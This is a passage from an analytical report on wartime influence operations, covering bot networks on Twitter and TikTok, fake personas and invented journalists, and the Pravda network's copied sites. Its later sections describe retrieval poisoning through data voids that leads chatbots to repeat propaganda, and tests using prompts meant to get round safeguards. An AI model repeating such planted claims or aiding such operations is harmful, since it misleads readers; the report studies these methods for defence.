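|---|---|---|
| Share of bots | 60–80% of tweets (press release); 54% of scored accounts | 20% of scored accounts |
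| Messages | Both sides, two weeks | Pro-Russian, six months |
| Accounts scored | Random sample of those that tweeted in English | The 62.5% for which Botometer returned a score |
| Counted as a bot if | The highest of six scores was above 0.43 | The bot score was above 0.5 |

Smart and colleagues counted tweets while Geissler and colleagues counted accounts, but this explains only a small part of the gap between their figures. The bots Geissler and colleagues identified produced about a quarter of the messages, so counting messages would raise their figure only from 20% to around 25%. Smart and colleagues also included both sides, which should have lowered their figure, if anything, because Geissler and colleagues found fewer bots among Ukraine's supporters.

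The cut-off is therefore the most likely main cause, though missing accounts may also have contributed. Geissler and colleagues had no score for more than a third of the accounts they studied, partly because Twitter had already acted against some of them, and those probably included more bots than the rest.

Neither figure is a precise measurement. As a check, Geissler and colleagues ran 2,661 of their accounts through a second program, Bot Sentinel, which flags trolls and coordinated accounts as well as bots. Botometer flagged 25% of them and Bot Sentinel 27%. The researchers found this reassuring, but the two programs agreed on only 62% of the accounts, about what would be expected if both had labelled accounts at random at those rates. Such errors, whose causes are discussed in a later section, matter here because the findings about who reposted whom depend on labelling individual accounts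 correctly.

### What bots and humans reacted to

*Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Geissler and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses the same pro-Russian tweets to examine what an account does after someone replies to it, which repost counts don't show. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and estimates which rewards would explain it.

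In their model, an account is in one of four situations: someone has reposted it, someone has replied in support, someone has replied in opposition, or nobody has reacted. It then posts something new, reposts someone else, replies or does nothing. For each account, the method estimates a reward for each of the 16 combinations of situation and response. For example, if an account nearly always posts a new tweet after someone reposts it, that combination gets a high reward.

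Both bots and humans were most likely to act after someone had reposted them. Bots kept posting and reposting whatever the reaction, but responded more to supportive replies than to opposing ones. Humans were more likely to respond to opposition, which the researchers took as a sign that they were willing to argue. The researchers suggest that the bots were trying to generate traffic and get hashtags into the trend list. This agrees with the earlier study, but in both cases the effect on the list is inferred.

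The sample was small and unusual because the method requires accounts that regularly post and receive responses. It covered 642 accounts with bot scores, about 70 of which were bots. It excluded bots that only repost and get no responses, which may be the most common kind. The "opposing" replies also included neutral ones, so some of the apparent human preference for argument may be ordinary conversation. A "reward" in this model summarises an account's habit and doesn't show what its operator wanted.

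### One account, one video

On TikTok, a network doesn't need a trending hashtag to reach strangers, because the app tests videos from unknown accounts on real viewers. A Russian operation in 2023 relied on this so heavily that almost every account posted only one video.

The BBC and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, investigated the network together. Reporters found nearly 800 fake accounts with stolen profile pictures, including some of film stars, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*. The videos, many with AI-generated narration, suggested that Ukrainian officials and their families were buying villas and luxury cars during the war. TikTok told the BBC that using one video per account was a new tactic meant to avoid detection and manipulate the recommendation system.

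DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* (2023) gives view counts for four of these videos, all posted in July 2023 and aimed at Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, or his daughter. They had about 27,000, 405,000, 1.5 million and 1.7 million views. The two least-viewed videos were posted on the same day and told similar stories about a villa, yet one got fifteen times as many views as the other. None of the accounts had an earlier video that could have won them followers.

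View counts like these make it very likely that TikTok recommended the videos widely, although some views may have come from other fake accounts. In the weeks after the BBC reported the network, its reporters also saw TikTok recommend dozens more videos that seemed to belong to the network. This doesn't show how often other users saw them, because the reporters had spent months looking for such videos and TikTok bases its suggestions on what a user has watched.

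Real people's posts later brought the claims some of their audience. A former Soviet intelligence officer with 1.3 million YouTube subscribers repeated one of the claims in a video that had more than 780,000 views. On X, one account's copy of the villa video had 2.3 million views, more than the TikTok original, despite a note from other users pointing out that the villa was still for sale.

Reznikov lost his job that September. His daughter told the BBC she thought the videos had played a part. His ministry also faced a real scandal over inflated prices for army supplies, though nobody had accused him personally of corruption. DFRLab thought the scandal had probably helped the videos spread. Neither investigation separates the effect of the videos on his dismissal from that of the scandal.

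### Hundreds of copies of the same video

Later networks aimed at Ukrainians used repetition too, and drew on an existing dispute about conscription. Euromaidan Press' *Massive Russian TikTok bot network launches blitzkrieg on Ukrainian mobilization* (2024) summarises an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, which found more than 2,000 fake accounts with names such as "I love Ukraine" that shared identical videos against mobilisation. One employee found them all in a day, using TikTok's website and Google.

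The accounts promoted a hashtag meaning "this is not my Ukraine". At the end of July 2024, TikTok's trend tool listed it among the three most popular hashtags, with 41,000 posts and 10 million views in a week. This is the strongest evidence in the TikTok cases that a fake campaign's slogan reached a ranked list, because the figures came from TikTok.

It's less clear who put the hashtag there. Texty attributed a little over 4 million views across a few weeks to the fake accounts, so most of the hashtag's 10 million views in that one week apparently went to videos from other accounts, which could have been real users or fake accounts that Texty missed. Texty warned that real users could start using the hashtag, but didn't establish whether they had.

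In April 2025, Meduza's *The platform where bot farms are still effective* summarised a report by the Ukrainian newspaper Ukrainska Pravda on how bot farms promote videos on TikTok. Operators set up accounts with few followers and little profile information, then post the same emotional video from hundreds of them within a day. Bots like the video, comment on it and watch it to the end. According to the report, TikTok's algorithm treats this activity as a sign of genuine popularity and shows the video to more people.

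The last step is a claim about how the algorithm behaves, which Ukrainska Pravda doesn't appear to have measured. As the previous section noted, an operator can't ensure that its bots are among a new video's first viewers. Bots could open the video directly, but TikTok hasn't said how much weight it gives such views.

Posting many copies of a video could work even if the fake engagement doesn't. If each upload had a 1% chance of catching on, at least one of 300 uploads would succeed about 95% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because copies of a dull video are all dull and TikTok removes or limits some duplicates, but it would explain why operators accept that most of their accounts will reach almost nobody.

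In late March 2025, as Ukrainian troops withdrew from Russia's Kursk region, some videos showed AI-generated soldiers giving their "last words" and accusing their commanders of abandoning them. Ukrainska Pravda reported that the videos received millions of views. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, described another wave that December, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025).

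Ukrainska Pravda argues that Russia pays to get a topic trending, and that Ukrainian users then make their own videos about it because it attracts views. In June 2024, videos about enlistment offices drew 470 million views on Ukrainian TikTok. Anger about conscription could account for many of those views without any help from Russia.

Some networks spread Russian propaganda unintentionally. *How TikTok is turning into an AI dump*, another Texty investigation, describes 300 channels that ran YouTube videos through automated processing and passed them off as their own, copying the propaganda along with the rest of the material. Operators can also reach people without a recommendation algorithm. On Telegram, DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) counted 3,634 automated accounts commenting in channels aimed at occupied parts of Ukraine.

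### What TikTok has removed

TikTok publishes the number of accounts in each network it removes and how many followers they had. It attributes the network that the BBC and DFRLab investigated to operators in Russia, and its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2023) lists 12,820 accounts in that network. The table also includes other networks from the same quarter, from the enforcement report for the third quarter of 2022, and from a report for late 2025 that TikTok published on the Transparency Centre, a website for reports under the EU's code on disinformation.

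| Removed | Run from | Audience | Accounts | Followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Sept 2022 | Russia | Germany, Italy, UK | 1,686 | 133,564 | 79 |
| July–Sept 2023 | Russia | Europe, including Germany and Ukraine | 12,820 | 847,760 | 66 |
| July–Sept 2023 | Ukraine | Ukraine (raising money for the military) | 2,350 | 81,570 | 35 |
| July–Sept 2023 | Ukraine | Ukraine (misinformation videos) | 302 | 57,806 | 191 |
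| July–Sept 2023 | Russia | Seven countries, including Germany and Turkey | 19 | 217,008 | 11,421 |
| July–Dec 2025 | Ukraine | Russia (accounts posing as news) | 35 | 1,184,387 | 33,840 |
| July–Dec 2025 | Belarus | Russian speakers in Ukraine | 16 | 37,680 | 2,355 |

The last column shows two methods. Networks with thousands of accounts had a few dozen followers per account and depended on TikTok to find them viewers. The smallest networks built large followings, often by posing as news outlets. Operators in both Russia and Ukraine used both methods. One of the largest networks that TikTok removed in early 2024 was pro-Ukrainian and had more than 2 million followers, according to The Day's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024).

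The villa and car accounts averaged only 66 followers, but DFRLab thought the whole network had probably drawn hundreds of millions of views. TikTok's tables don't include views, so outsiders can't check that estimate or compare it with figures for the other networks.

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported removing only four networks that dealt with the war, with 114 accounts in total. Operators may have moved to fewer and more carefully built accounts, or TikTok may be missing the large networks. Independent researchers can't easily check which is true, because TikTok approved no applications to use its research data on the war during those six months, though it doesn't say how many it received.

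### What the app showed to Ukrainians

Two small tests looked at the videos that TikTok offers to people in Ukraine. For one of them, ITV News' *Inside the disinformation battlefield for Ukraine on TikTok* (2024), reporters used the app with a Ukrainian SIM card. Within hours the feed was full of videos that opposed conscription, stoked fear or gave advice on avoiding the draft. The reporters don't say which videos they lingered on, which would have affected what TikTok showed them next.

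In September 2025, Ukraine's Institute of Mass Information reviewed the videos that TikTok showed under popular hashtags such as "Ukraine news". Detector Media's *Instead of news, TikTok fed analysts 30 fake and manipulative posts* reports that each hashtag brought up around 145 videos, almost the same each time. The analysts judged 17 fake and 13 manipulative, together about a fifth of a typical selection.

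In both tests, people observed directly what the app displayed, but neither test traced the videos to a network of fake accounts. Some of the videos the Institute found came from former Ukrainian politicians posting under their own names.

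## Fake personas that gather real followers in the Iran and Gaza wars

The networks in the Ukraine war mostly tried to reach strangers straight away, through trend lists or TikTok's trials of new videos. Several operations in the Iran and Gaza wars first built up real followers for their personas by posting landscapes, jokes or local politics, and then turned to the war.

This could work on X, which favours posts from accounts a user follows and uses the user's past reactions to predict future ones. If someone has liked ten of a persona's photographs of Skye, X's model may well predict a like for the eleventh post, even if it is about an air strike. The ten likes are genuine, so a platform that discounts likes from bots would still count them. If followers then ignore the war posts, the predictions should fall and the persona should lose its advantage, though no published study appears to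 have measured how quickly.

### Where the tactic tends to fail

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told Tuquero that Iran's campaigns make accounts by hand, work them into particular online communities and later use the influence the accounts have gained. Some operations also approach journalists or politicians.

Even a detailed fake persona can be exposed by how its account behaves or where it is based. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) describes a network whose personas included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed backstory and several AI-generated photographs. Meta found the network through coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence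 ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram listed the account of one self-described American freelance writer as based in Iran.

An operator can also impersonate a real person. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an operator who gave the AI model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. AI may also take over opening and running accounts. Meta has begun to see this, and *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports on it in more detail.

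Many personas fail to find an audience. OpenAI (2025) found that typical posts by Iranian accounts posing as Latinos had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Another Iranian operation, which OpenAI exposed in August 2024, mixed its politics with harmless comments on fashion and beauty, but most of its posts still drew few or no reactions, according to OPB's *OpenAI says Iranian group using ChatGPT tried to sow division* (2024).

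Personas that do find an audience run into trouble when they start posting about the war, because their followers came for something else and researchers can easily spot a sudden change of subject across dozens of accounts. A later section covers simulations of how far a few well-placed accounts could shift a community's views.

Journalists and politicians have larger audiences than most personas, but they can check who is writing to them. One Iranian network removed by Meta tagged American journalists and politicians in its Instagram posts to invite them to collaborate. Instagram shows a joint post to the followers of both accounts, so a single joint post could have reached more people than months of posting memes. Meta doesn't report that anyone accepted.

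### The networks Meta reported in 2026

Meta reported four Iranian networks in 2026, one in March and three in August. The table also includes the Israeli for-hire network from the August report, because Iran was one of its eight target countries.

| Run from | Audience | Removed | Instagram followers | Followers elsewhere | Engagement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (March) | United States | About 300 accounts and Pages | 41,000 | Not given | "Minimal" from real users |
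| Iran (August) | Five African countries | 34 accounts, 13 Pages, 1 Group | 4,200 | 12,800 (Pages), 400 (Group) | Not given |
| Iran (August) | Mainly Azerbaijan | 111 accounts, 7 Pages | 77,200 | 23,600 (Pages) | Not given |
| Iran (August) | United States | 35 accounts | 79,400 | Not given | Not given |
| Israel (August) | Eight countries, including Iran | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | 248,000 | 32,500 (Pages) | Not given |

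The March network began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. It built what looked like grassroots media brands that mixed criticism of Israel and US policy with general news. A second layer of accounts amplified the posts. Meta removed the network late in 2025. It is the only one of the five networks with any statement about engagement, and that statement suggests most of its 41,000 followers weren't paying much attention.

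The US-facing network in the August report had almost twice as many Instagram followers but about a ninth as many accounts. Its personas posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and ran political meme accounts. Memes may explain the larger following, but Meta doesn't say which accounts drew the followers or how many of the followers were real.

The other two Iranian networks tried harder to fit in locally. The one aimed at Africa posted in existing activist groups on Facebook, where it didn't need followers of its own. The one aimed at Azerbaijan gave each of its invented news brands a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the EU, and avoided openly pro-Iranian language. It also commented on posts by real Azerbaijani media. Both networks used fake accounts to boost their own posts, including by commenting on them.

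The Israeli network had the largest following, at 248,000, but that figure is a poor measure of interest in the war. Its operators posed as local brands, religious organisations and activists, and worked for several clients, so the total includes people who followed accounts about French or Angolan politics. It may also include some of the network's own automated accounts.

Meta linked the US-facing network to "actors in Iran" and the other network to "individuals based in Israel," but did not name either government as responsible.

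### From Scottish independence to the Iran war

On 11 March 2026, the day Meta announced its first takedown, Clemson published *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), a study of another Iranian network. The study links at least 62 accounts to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. One group of accounts wrote in Spanish and claimed to live in places such as Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. The other wrote in English and claimed to be from Scotland, England or Ireland.

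The fake personas mentioned in the first section spent months collecting followers on X, Instagram and Bluesky, according to Euronews (2026). The Scottish ones shared pictures of the landscape, supported independence and criticised the British government. The accounts began posting Iranian propaganda within a day of the first strikes.

The accounts built their audiences quickly. *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* (Kornick, 2026) reports that most were less than a year old, though some dated from December 2023. The Clemson Media Forensics Hub had described the same method in an earlier report on IRGC-linked accounts, which had by then been active on X for more than a year.

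The network's reach is harder to establish. The New York Post (2026) counts 47 accounts on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky, one fewer than the study's total. It reports that the X accounts wrote 59,403 original posts, which users reposted thousands of times, "potentially reaching millions". Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that some posts went viral and that the network's posts drew millions of likes and reposts in total.

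The two outlets report different figures, but even two million reactions would average only about 34 per post. A few viral posts probably account for much of the total. Neither outlet says how many reactions came after the accounts began posting about the war, so the likes may have been mostly for posts about Scottish independence.

Meta said on the same day that it hadn't yet seen significant new influence campaigns about the war, because operators need time to build them. Clemson's finding is compatible with that, since operators who already had accounts with followers only had to change what they posted about.

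### Seven journalists who did not exist

Personas can also reach people through someone else's followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven Western journalists and commentators and offered their articles, mostly on the war between the United States and Iran, to real publications.

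They gave ChatGPT a draft in English, asked how well it met an outlet's submission guidelines, revised it and had ChatGPT write the email to the editor. Some of the seven personas had profiles on several platforms, so an editor who looked up a name would find a biography, earlier articles and what looked like an active person.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The first appeared in July 2025, and the pace increased in March 2026, after the war began. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One of the seven also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can publish without an editor's approval.

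The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in Florida, ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", the supposed American freelancer with the Iranian location label. The publisher didn't check who Hoskins was because the column came through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice said it hadn't known either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Such articles deceived readers about who was making the arguments, though, as Mina points out, the arguments themselves weren't necessarily false.

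Some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts, and one had almost two million Facebook followers in August 2026, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The recommender handles such a post as coming from an outlet that its readers chose to follow, so the persona needs no followers. The follower count is only the possible audience. OpenAI concluded that campaigns placing stories in established media had reached more people than those relying on fake accounts, but the news reports give no figures for how many people read the articles.

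The operation also posted comments in Persian and English, often minutes apart. It aimed more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian at Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

The operators' internal reports made the campaign look successful by counting the views of the posts they had commented on. An unread comment under a post with a million views would have counted as a million views. OpenAI called the measure misleading. It thought the campaign was probably for hire, though it couldn't identify the firm. The inflated count is a reason to distrust any figure that a hired firm reports to its client.

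OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on a six-step scale that measures how far an operation spreads, from a single platform to other platforms and established media. The scale doesn't measure whether the material changed anyone's mind.

Removing the accounts didn't quickly stop the articles. Meta's March announcement had already exposed "Michael Harrison", one of the seven names. OpenAI had closed all the ChatGPT accounts by August, yet the latest article it found appeared in October. The operators may have written it earlier or carried on without ChatGPT.

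### Operations for Israel

Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of more than 50 X accounts that called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) found that the operators had created almost all the accounts in 2023 but posted 99.5% of the material from January 2025 onward. Clemson had found the first 37 accounts, and Linvill, who co-wrote the report, has helped expose covert networks on both sides.

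The most striking evidence is the timing of posts on 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners. All times are Tehran time.

- **11:17:** The strikes begin.
- **11:52:** A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison.
- **12:05:** Another posts an AI-generated video of a strike on the prison gate.
- **12:06:** The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find appears on X.
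- **12:18:** The strikes end.
- **12:36:** The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and says the area is safe.

Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators had probably known about the attack in advance. The operators could have written the first post without advance knowledge, since it came 35 minutes after the first strike. The fake video is better evidence, but a prepared team could have made a short clip in 48 minutes with the AI tools of the time, and the researchers accept that the operators could conceivably have made it quickly. A second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last strike strengthens their case, as do the at least nine images or videos of supposed unrest that the network posted on 13 June, the first day of the war.

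The researchers found that the evidence best fitted an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. They thought American involvement was less likely and another government's was unlikely. The accounts mostly posted during Middle Eastern working hours, and Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video. Neither fact shows who ran the accounts, and the researchers say they can't attribute the network conclusively.

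PRISONBREAK largely skipped building an audience gradually, and its accounts had published only a handful of reposts before 2025. To reach readers, they posted in X Communities, which are discussion groups, including several for opponents of the Iranian government. They also used a group whose 17,600 members promised to follow one another, which raises follower counts without attracting interested readers.

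The network may also have bought engagement. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reposted a message from a related account, @TelAviv_Tehran. They judged that 70 of them were probably selling engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

The calls to go to Evin received almost no genuine engagement, except for one that got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Videos of people supposedly shouting against Iran's leader from their balconies got 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than the network's posts normally got. At least one had few reactions for its views. Paid promotion or the Communities could explain the view counts. Iran blocks X, so people in Tehran would have needed a way around the block to see any of these posts.

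The network didn't bring a crowd to the prison, but its fake video reached a wider audience because several international news organisations republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. As with the invented journalists, established media spread the material further than the personas could.

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli company STOIC used OpenAI's models to create personas and write comments, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). OpenAI closed the accounts in May 2024, along with others linked to Russia, China and Iran. The Decoder notes that these campaigns also replied to their own posts, and that none got much interaction from real users.

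OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports "no significant audience increase due to our services". This finding covers only what the company's models added to the campaigns' reach, not how many people saw them. But it fits the other evidence about STOIC, which could produce comments cheaply but had few readers.

### Real users who share a state's narrative

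A post that serves the Iranian government's interests may come from an Iranian officer or from an American who opposes the war. A study of Bluesky by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows how hard it is to tell the two apart by what they post.

CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* covers 9,012 posts from 28 February to 31 March 2026. Researchers looked through Bluesky's Discover feed and chose 19 accounts that resembled known Iranian operations. The signs included bot-like posting, bursts of reposts, little genuine engagement and links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. The researchers also looked for anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump themes.

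The links to flagged websites are fairly specific evidence, but the themes aren't. CSIS cites a poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of the war. An American who spent March angrily reposting news about petrol prices and the bombing of a school in Minab would match several of the criteria. CSIS says its findings don't prove Iranian control of any account, but elsewhere in the report it refers to "Iran's disinformation campaign" as if that were settled.

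Posts that played on divisions within the United States and its allies did best, averaging 470 likes and 150 reposts. Posts presenting Iran as both a victim and militarily successful averaged 138 likes and 45 reposts. Covert accounts may get more engagement by playing on existing arguments than by praising Iran, which would fit the personas that Clemson found.

However, the averages don't measure the 19 accounts' own popularity. About 42% of the posts were reposts of other people's messages, and these appear to be counted with all the original messages' likes. The category about divisions contains roughly 2,070 posts, so a single message with 20,000 likes would raise its average by almost 10 likes.

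The 19 accounts circulated within 15 separate communities and rarely reached beyond them. Their repost patterns also varied widely. One account received 5,489 reposts from 3,048 users, while another received 2,268 from only 587, or almost four each. The counts alone can't show whether the second account's repeat reposts came from loyal readers or from accounts working together.

A stronger test would apply the same criteria both to accounts that other evidence already ties to Iran, such as the five Clemson found on Bluesky, and to known American opponents of the war. The share of those opponents wrongly flagged would be the false positive rate. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 19 were just people who disliked the war.

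## Filling search results and chatbot answers with copied sites

Unlike the invented journalists, who needed editors to accept their work, a propaganda website needs nobody's approval. It can reach readers without followers or likes if it ranks high in search results. Search engines rank pages by how well they match a query and how reliable they seem. An operator can't easily outrank Reuters for "war in Ukraine", but may have no competition in searches for a claim that only its own sites have published.

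### Questions that few other pages answer

In 2019, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described "data voids", searches that return few results, none, or only bad ones. War creates many of them because armies claim to have captured villages that no reporter can reach, and rumours spread before anyone has checked them.

Russia's defence ministry announced in July 2026 that its troops had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that rates websites for disinformation risk, reports that they had not. But only Russian state-aligned sites covered the supposed capture, so a search returned the claim without a correction.

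In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot with web access turns a question into search queries, gets back a ranked list of pages, and adds text from some of them to the model's input before the model writes an answer. A reader might notice that a page of links leads only to Russian state media, but can't tell this from a chatbot's answer alone unless the answer mentions it.

When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large simply answered yes and named the ministry as its source. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers fell into four categories, one being that there was no evidence for the claim, so asking each question only once can easily give a misleading result.

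One person with a single web page can fill a gap in search results. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a page in February 2026 ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim within about 24 hours. Despite the paper's title, that is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through search.

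### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to fill search results with copies is the Pravda network, which is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts 150 domains in the Pravda network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). About 40 are Russian-language sites with names such as Kherson-News.ru, about 70 target Europe, and others cover a single subject, such as NATO or Donald Trump. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, as the operators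 moved their sites to one central address. ISD's *Link by link* counts more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites. The site counts differ partly because the operators keep reorganising the network.

The sites publish almost no original material. CEDMO, a Central European research network, examined over 4.3 million articles and traced them to more than 8,000 sources, with Telegram supplying as much as 75% of the material. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* lists the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti and the broadcaster RT among the most-used sources. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), more than twenty of the sites carried the same unsupported story in February 2026, claiming that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister by telephone that the front was in a "catastrophic" state. Someone who searched for the call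 in several languages would have found what looked like several outlets confirming it.

Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and an average of 43 followers for the network's Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the operators were probably writing for AI models instead of people. The small readership fits that theory, but it could also mean that a contractor is paid by the article and has no need to attract readers.

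Evidence of intent is more direct for another operator, the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind several fake account networks. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its documents, which include plans for sites resembling Wikipedia that would influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). A project for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

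Several things help copied pages rank. Viginum found that the Pravda network optimises its pages for search engines. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, points out that a new address lets search engines index RT articles that they would block on RT's own site. Links from other sites can also help, even when they come from critics, because search engines generally treat a link as a sign that a page matters. ISD found hundreds of webpages that link to the network, some of them on the sites of the Washington Post and George Mason University. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes.

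### Three tests of chatbots in 2025

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. For *Talking points*, an ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots more general questions about the war and recorded which sources they cited.

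| Test | Answers | Questions | Repeated a false claim | Linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 from 4 chatbots | 15 questions in five languages | Not measured | Two links in total |

The first two tests found links to Pravda at fairly similar rates. They disagree mainly about how often chatbots endorsed what they found.

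Differences in wording probably explain much of that gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around safeguards. When it asked why Zelenskyy had banned Trump's app Truth Social, which he hadn't, six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and the answers contained no links to Pravda, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

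NewsGuard calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug" in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, because some people do use chatbots that way. That is a fair reason to test them, but 150 of the 450 prompts were malign and about 151 answers were false, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often innocent questions drew false answers. The ISD test reported results separately for each type of question. Russian state-attributed sources, such as RT and sites tied to the intelligence services, appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

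Chatbots were also more likely to link to Pravda when asked about obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues asked three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. Another five questions closely matched particular Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to Pravda. ISD asked about well-covered subjects such as refugees and peace talks, which may be why it found only two Pravda links.

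The tests also used different measures. NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They say NewsGuard also counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules class such answers as debunks, so the criticism seems to apply only to answers that hedged. ISD didn't measure whether answers agreed with the Russian sources they cited, and an answer about peace talks can cite a Russian ministry for good reason.

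The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. Of the 34 links that Alyukov and colleagues found, 28 came from Microsoft's Copilot and the rest from Grok. The Decoder reports that Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and switched to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The answers in the Harvard study, collected on 22 April, suggest that the change was incomplete.

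### Data voids or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not manipulation, explained their results. They argued that if the Pravda network had broadly influenced the chatbots, its links would also have appeared in answers to general questions. They also thought that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

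The pattern of links supports the first part of this. The second part is less convincing, because nobody can predict every question people will ask, and an operator who copies everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without finding them first. The two explanations are compatible, because a void makes the manipulation possible.

Voids filled by Pravda also don't explain most of the false answers in the study. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and it never linked to Pravda. Those errors may have come from other websites, from training or from the model guessing. Similarly, only 56 answers in NewsGuard's results linked to Pravda's false stories, and some of those were debunks, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. However, two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources at all.

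### Retests in 2026

Chatbots have changed considerably since those tests. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions in mid-July, with one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

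NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, a lenient test, since one good link was enough even if nobody would have clicked it. Even so, the search engines let false stories go unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims more than half the time. Google objected that such queries are rare.

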